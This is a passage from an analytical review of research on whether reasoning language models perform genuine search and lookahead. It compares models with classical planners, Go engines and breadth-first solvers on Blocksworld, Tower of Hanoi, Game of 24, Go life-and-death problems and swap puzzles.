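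Their position is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that intermediate tokens improve accuracy, and they say that the tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret, not that they never do. They also exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself, which covers much of the work on deleting and altering steps. As a speculative alternative, they propose that a model learns to write an addition to its own prompt. For a task *T*, it learns to produce some text *PA* for which

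P(the model solves *T* when given *T* + *PA*) > P(the model solves *T* when given *T* alone)

The added text could satisfy this inequality even if it were meaningless to a reader. A correct written search would also satisfy it, so the proposal is not an argument against search.

Kambhampati, one of several researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, said that these models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He doubts that a model describes its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because he considers that harder than guessing the solution. The theory of chain of thought suggests that guessing is harder when a problem needs a long series of dependent operations.

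Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed recent critiques of AI reasoning. He attributed prominent negative results from Apple to a quirk of training that he says does not affect GPT-5.5 or later models. He also pointed to OpenAI's 2026 solution of an open mathematical problem and said that its model reasons as a human would. But according to Quanta Magazine, the reasoning OpenAI published was a rewritten summary, so outside researchers cannot test which parts of the original trace affected the proof. A correct proof is evidence of the model's ability but does not show how the model used its abandoned attempts.

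Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute holds a view closer to the experimental evidence. She accepts that writing the text improves results, but says that it does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. All the researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that failures in some models, especially small open ones, may not occur in the newest systems. The same may be true of the four-in-a-row study's findings, although Zhao and colleagues found decorative steps in much newer models.

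### Switching answers without words

A model may also revise its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal activity through the same block of layers before producing a token. Because developers trained it to stop after varying numbers of passes, researchers can read its current answer after each pass.

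The study used 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and put the options in 25 different orders. It counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three consecutive passes, another later led for at least three, and the model finished on the second. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked how biologists classify starfish, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% it ended on the correct answer.

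Huginn also took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. The study describes all this as search and reports that cases with backtracking were 34% more accurate than those without. But it did not test whether accuracy fell when the model was prevented from backtracking, so the difference may partly reflect which questions lead the model to backtrack.

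Switching among given options is not lookahead. The question supplies all four answers, so the model does not have to generate any, and choosing "fish" does not lead to a new state that the model could evaluate. A system that gradually weighed the evidence for four fixed answers could also change which one it ranked first, without simulating future states. In the Sokoban and chess networks, by contrast, researchers could identify moves that the network planned to make later. Showing lookahead in Huginn would require a task in which one action changes what is possible next, and evidence that the model represents those later states before it chooses.

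## Reasoning models and search algorithms on the same problems

Chess engines and route planners are undisputed examples of search programs, so researchers can use them as a reference for reasoning models. They give both kinds of system the same problems and compare how many each solves, how much work each does and where each fails. This works even when a developer keeps the model's full trace secret, because researchers need only the model's answers.

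### Stacking blocks against a classical planner

A *classical planner* is a program that takes a formal description of the available actions, the starting state and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In September 2024, Valmeekam and two colleagues compared an early version of o1 with the planner Fast Downward on PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. On 600 Blocksworld problems, o1 wrote a valid plan 97.8% of the time, far more often than any ordinary language model they had tested. Fast Downward solved all 600, averaging about a quarter of a second each.

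They then disguised the problems by replacing their vocabulary, so that "pick up" became "attack", for example. This left the logic unchanged, so it wouldn't affect a planner that uses only the rules, but o1's score fell to 52.8%. It also solved only about 24% of undisguised problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. Of 100 problems with no solution, o1 identified 27% as unsolvable and wrote a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54%.

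The unsolvable problems are the best test of systematic search, and the early o1 usually failed them. It could still have been using a less systematic search, like hill climbing.

Newer models have closed much of the gap in problems solved. In late 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Disguising the vocabulary lowered every model's score, but by less than in earlier studies. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full reasoning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of this success came from search in the trace.

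### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.

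The models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

A reply by Alex Lawsen, which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author, made two main objections. The first was that the task required the models to write out every move. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, which would take more than 160,000 tokens at five tokens per move, but the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models could write it. The second was that some larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle have no solution, and the scoring counted it as a failure when a model did not solve them.

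A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, partly supported both sides. Models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of characters when tested only on solvable versions. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when they could work in stages. Eight discs need only 255 moves, so output length does not explain that failure.

Neither side's results on the Tower of Hanoi provide much evidence about search, because the puzzle does not require it. To move eight discs, a solver moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the seven on top of it, applying the same method to each smaller stack. A model that knows this procedure never has to compare alternatives, so its results would show whether it can follow a long procedure accurately.

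### The same model with and without a search program

The Game of 24 does involve choosing between alternatives. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, compared language models with conventional searches on 100 of its harder puzzles. Depth-first search solved all of them after visiting 1,623 states on average, and breadth-first search after 3,429. (Their counts exceed the 1,464 states in the full tree described earlier, perhaps because they treat 4 − 9 and 9 − 4 as separate moves.)

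They gave the models either a general request to search or detailed instructions for doing so:

| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | General request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 24% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | – | 62% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 puzzles only | – | 85% | 95% |

For the two reasoning models, the middle column gives results from their normal way of answering, which Lin and colleagues already regard as search. R1's improvement from 85% to 95% is a difference of two puzzles, too few to show that the instructions helped. After reading the traces, Lin and colleagues describe both reasoning models as producing and checking candidate answers until one works, much as Xiang and colleagues described QwQ.

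Lin and colleagues also built SeaL, a search program that uses a language model to guide its search. At each state, the program prompts the model for a complete solution and checks it. If the solution is wrong, the program lists the possible next states. The model rejects those that look hopeless and ranks the rest, and the program explores the best one first. With GPT-4o, SeaL solved 99% of the puzzles, visiting about 66 states on average.

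The same GPT-4o solved 31% of the puzzles when it had to carry out the search itself, compared with 99% when the program kept track of the states, checked the answers and went back when a branch failed. Its failures therefore cannot come only from a lack of arithmetic knowledge. Plain depth-first search solves every puzzle without a language model, so the 99% does not measure GPT-4o's ability. GPT-4o's contribution was to reduce the number of states visited by 96%.

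On Blocksworld, SeaL visited between 69 and 161 states per problem, depending on the model, compared with about 18,500 for depth-first search. This does not necessarily save computation, because a conventional program can expand a state almost instantly, while SeaL may have to call a large neural network several times.

SeaL can miss a solution if the model rejects a state that leads to it. A variant called SeaL-C tries the model's suggestions first and then every remaining legal move. Like a conventional search, it is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, and good suggestions help it find one sooner.

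### Life-and-death problems in Go

Games with an opponent give clearer evidence of lookahead than number puzzles do. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a group by surrounding it completely. In a *life-and-death problem*, the player must find the move that saves a threatened group or kills the opponent's. The relevant stones usually occupy one part of the board.

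*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 such problems, 200 at each of three levels. The standard solutions average about three moves for easy problems, seven for medium ones and twelve for hard ones. The model either chooses its first move from four options or, in the open version, finds the move on the board. Only the first move counts towards the score.

The models were compared with two search programs, Smargo and KataGo. Smargo runs Monte Carlo tree search without any learned knowledge of which moves are good, and judges positions by playing them out until the local fight is settled. KataGo, a strong Go engine, also searches a tree but uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Each program could expand its tree up to 200 times per problem.

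| Correct first moves, four options / open | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% / 65% | 40% / 21% | 33% / 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% / 28% | 28% / 11% | 34% / 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% / 17% | 26% / 8% | 34% / 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without long reasoning | 39% / 16% | 24% / 7% | 32% / 6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33% / 5% | 32% / 1% | 22% / 1% |
| KataGo | 97% / 49% | 75% / 46% | 58% / 43% |

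Guessing among four options would score 25%, so most of the models' scores on medium and hard problems are only slightly better than chance. The open version is more informative because a random guess is almost never right. Gemini's 19% on hard problems in that version is well above chance, though less than half of KataGo's score.

Bai and colleagues conclude that language models fall between blind search and guided search. Their evidence is convincing for the comparison with guided search but weak for the comparison with blind search. According to their list of settings, the search programs ran on 300 problems. If these were divided equally among the levels, Monte Carlo tree search picked the right answer from four options on 87 of them. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Some of the wrong options also came from moves that the two search programs had proposed, which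 may have made the test harder for those programs.

In the open version, the unguided search ran far too few trials. It considered about 50 to 65 moves at the widest point of its tree, so if most of these were first moves, each received only three or four of the 200 trials. Beating such a program takes little skill. Yet it was a real search by any definition, with trees of 7,000 to 11,000 positions. It scored 1% on hard problems, which shows how badly a real search can do without a good evaluator or enough time.

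### Why Gemini beat KataGo on easy problems

Gemini solved 65% of the easy open problems and KataGo solved 49%, although KataGo solved 97% of the same kind of problem when it had four options. The way KataGo was tested may explain its lower score on the open problems. It is built to win whole games, and Bai and colleagues let it play anywhere under ordinary full-game rules. They told Gemini in the prompt that it was solving a life-and-death problem. KataGo had no such instruction and may have chosen a more valuable move elsewhere on a largely empty board.

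KataGo's other scores support this explanation. Its score in the open version fell only from 49% to 43% between easy and hard problems, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting it. Bai and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch in Logos, a language model trained on KataGo's games, and left it out of the results because it often continued the game elsewhere instead of solving the local problem. A version of KataGo restricted to the relevant part of the board would be a fairer opponent for Gemini.

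DeepSeek's R1 model wrote between 11,000 and 15,000 tokens per problem and its V3.2 model wrote fewer than 3,000, but the two scored similarly at every level. V3.2 is newer and may know more about Go, so the longer reasoning may still have helped R1.

The models also had to work out the position from text or an image. Kimi solved 20% of easy open problems when it received the board as a grid of numbers, and 35% when it also received a list of coordinates. The problems were identical, so some of what looks like bad search is difficulty reading the board. In some of the failed traces that Bai and colleagues inspected, models confused coordinates or lost track of captured stones partway through a line, which violates the condition that the states be real.

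### A score for efficient search

Bai and colleagues wanted to measure more than accuracy, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro convert each trace into a tree of moves and replies, much as in the four-in-a-row study. Two experts checked 300 of these trees and accepted 93% to 98% of them, depending on the property they checked.

The trees then receive a *search efficiency* score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × [0.5 × (1 − *W*) + 0.3 × *F* + 0.2 × (1 − *R*)]

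*W* is the share of the tree beneath wrong first moves. *F* is 1 if the model explored the correct move first and 0 otherwise. *R* measures how late the correct move appeared. It equals the number of first moves explored before the correct one, divided by the number of first moves considered. If the correct move never appeared, *R* is 1.

Bai and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They tried four other combinations and found that the score still correlated strongly with accuracy (between 0.87 and 0.92). The exact weights therefore matter little, but all the combinations have a deeper problem, which three invented traces illustrate. Suppose C is the correct move:

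| Trace | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explores A, then B, then C, with 5, 5 and 10 positions | C | 32 |
| Mentions C, follows it for one reply and stops | C | 100 |
| Explores C, then A, with 10 positions each | A | 75 |

In the first trace, the model compares three moves and reaches the right conclusion, but the trace scores lowest. The second trace gets full marks, though the model may have recognized the answer immediately or been lucky. In the third, the model examines the right move first and rejects it, yet the trace scores more than twice as high as the first. The formula gives a higher score for a good initial guess, which helps a search but can also make it unnecessary.

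This also explains much of the correlation with accuracy. A model that can find the answer without searching is likely to mention it first and write most about it, so it will get a high score whether or not it searches. Bai and colleagues treat the correlation as a sign that their measure captures search better than a measure based on token use, but the correlation would appear even if the models mostly differed in how well they had learned Go shapes.

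The score is more useful when compared with chance. Suppose a solver takes the four options in random order and explores each equally. On average, *W* is 0.75, *F* is 0.25 and *R* is 0.375, which gives

100 × (0.125 + 0.075 + 0.125) = 32.5

On medium and hard problems with four options, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 37, and every other model scored between 30.1 and 34.3. The other models' visible exploration therefore showed almost no preference for the correct move. They may have been searching, but if so, their judgements did not lead them to the right branch.

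In the open version, unguided search scored 13.4 on hard problems, more than Kimi (10.4) or R1 (7.6), although it solved only 1% of them. About 12 of its 13.4 points come from the last term of the score. A program that tries every legal move always includes the correct one, which the models often omit.

That omission matters for diagnosing the models' failures. Bai and colleagues attribute many of them to exploring the wrong branches, but a model cannot explore a move it has not generated. Supplying the four options removes this obstacle, and the models still do badly on hard problems. They seem to be weak both at proposing the right move and at working out which proposal succeeds.

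Gemini's scores are especially hard to interpret because Google releases only summaries of its reasoning. The summaries include about two first moves per open problem, while Kimi's full traces include six to eight. The summaries may leave out moves that Gemini rejected, which would raise its score, or Gemini may consider fewer moves.

### Long sequences of swaps

The Go problems mix search with knowledge of the game. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper at the ICML conference, used puzzles with almost no knowledge to recall. The solver must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. For example, three swaps are enough to sort 3, 1, 4, 2:

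3 1 4 2 → 1 3 4 2 → 1 3 2 4 → 1 2 3 4

Guo and colleagues tested 12 models and measured a puzzle's depth by the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A model could use more swaps, as long as they led to the target. In one condition it had to reason in writing, and in another it could call a program that finds the solution by breadth-first search. These are some of the results for puzzles deeper than 20 swaps:

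| Model | Written reasoning | With the solver | Depth at which written reasoning falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 78% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 94% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 93% | 29 |

The 12 models solved 17–42% of the puzzles with written reasoning and 76–94% in the solver condition. Guo and colleagues say that breadth-first search solves the puzzles in under a tenth of a second. This is plausible for puzzles with 8 items, which have 40,320 possible orderings. Puzzles with 16 items have about 21 trillion, so a plain breadth-first search could not solve the deep ones that quickly.

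A program can still solve these swapping puzzles instantly, because they do not require search. The smallest number of swaps equals the number of pairs in the wrong order relative to the target. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order reduces this number by one, so a solver can keep making such swaps and never reach a dead end. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the difficulty is carrying out a simple procedure many times without a mistake.

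The study is therefore better evidence about whether written states stay correct than about how models choose between branches. Guo and colleagues measured the overlap between the states each model wrote and the states its moves actually produced, dividing the number of states in both lists by the number in at least one. The overlap fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50. In the failed traces they classified, 35% of failures came from mixing up parts of a state, 27% from applying a move incorrectly, and only 11% from looping.

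### An error rate that grows with each step

Guo and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model, in which the chance of an error at step *d* is

*ε*(*d*) = *ε*₀ + *γd* / *L*

Here *ε*₀ is the initial error rate, *γ* controls how quickly it rises, and *L* is the number of steps over which the model can keep track of its own states. Only the ratio *γ*/*L* can be estimated from the data. The chance of completing *m* steps without an error is then at most

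exp[−*mε*₀ − *γm*(*m* + 1) / (2*L*)]

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are *ε*₀ = 0.02 and *γ*/*L* = 0.001, so the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% by step 20, and the accuracy limit falls to 50% at about 22 steps. This point, called the *deterministic horizon*, lies between 19 and 31 steps for the 12 models. At 30 steps, GPT-4o's limit is about 34%, which matches its observed accuracy. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the limit at 30 steps would be 55%.

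The researchers fitted the formula's parameters to the same accuracy curve, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. A more flexible formula with one extra parameter fitted even better. The simpler formula also describes a single run in which any error causes failure. It leaves out backtracking, which a reasoning model might use to get past the horizon. A model that noticed a wrong state and returned to a correct one could do better than the formula predicts, and a model that explored several dead ends would take more steps than the puzzle's depth.

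Guo and colleagues suggest that errors increase because attention spreads over more tokens as the trace grows. In open models, they found that accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the required increase in errors. They attribute the rest to a decline in attention to the relevant states, which they did not measure. A transformer's total capacity does not explain the failures either, since they estimate the limit at about 18,000 bits and an ordering of 16 items needs only 44.

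The researchers also argue that training cannot remove the horizon. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions improved its accuracy on deep puzzles by only 0.9 percentage points. This is some evidence for their claim, but one small model and one modest set of examples cannot establish a limit for all transformers. The horizon was longer in larger models. It was 28 steps for the two models with at least 70 billion parameters that the researchers ran themselves, and 19 or 20 steps for the two with 7 or 8 billion.

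The evidence does not establish the claim that extended reasoning itself causes the failures. Accuracy fell as the puzzles became deeper, but the study did not randomly assign long and short traces on the same puzzle. When the researchers encouraged models to reason for longer, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

The numerical horizon will also soon be out of date, because the newest model in the study is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and several are from 2024. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort, so their horizons are lower bounds. Visible output was limited to 8,192 tokens, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge may have cut off some of the longest solutions.

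### When the model calls a solver

The scores of 76–94% with tools are weak evidence about a model's ability to search. The prompt named the solver and showed how to call it with the starting and target orderings. The model only had to copy the orderings correctly, read the result and explain it. The remaining failures came from mistakes in formatting, reading and copying, which is why larger models did better.

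With a solver, the search runs in another program, and the trace may contain only a request and a reply. The combined system can still meet the lookahead criterion, as Tree of Thoughts does with its controller, and it may also be the sensible way to build a planner. Guo and colleagues recommend handing exact calculations to tools as the number of steps nears the horizon, although the solver was more accurate at every depth they measured.

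On less clearly specified problems, the model has to decide what the states and legal moves are before it can call a solver, and it may have to try several descriptions before one works. A trace could contain real search at this stage even if a program does all the later search. The swap puzzles cannot show this because the prompt already supplies the description.

### Comparing behaviour as well as scores

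Whether a model's answer is right does not show whether the model searched. Comparisons with algorithms are more useful when they test how a solver's behaviour changes with the problem. For example, a program that searches by the rules gives equivalent answers when a problem's names or orientation change, and it has to look further ahead to find a deeper solution.

On the first test, models still differ from search programs. They score lower when planning problems are disguised and when a Go board is presented in certain different ways. Bai and colleagues also rotated Go problems by 180 degrees and found that models chose the equivalent move only 60% of the time. That trial used just 10 problems per model and asked for an answer without reasoning, so it shows how unstable the models' initial answers are, and a written search could correct those answers.

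The second test applies to the traces themselves. As the standard solutions to the Go problems grew from about three moves to twelve, the longest line in Kimi's trees stayed at around five links, one of which is usually the final verdict. R1's trees were no deeper. Both models followed some moves and replies, so their traces contain lookahead, but neither model looked further ahead when the problems required it.

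KataGo's search also settled on the correct branch faster and more firmly than the models did. In the models' traces, the share of effort spent on that branch rose and fell erratically. This could be because failed lines do little to redirect the models, or because the models evaluate branches unreliably. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give a model accurate verdicts on its branches and see whether it then explored the right ones.
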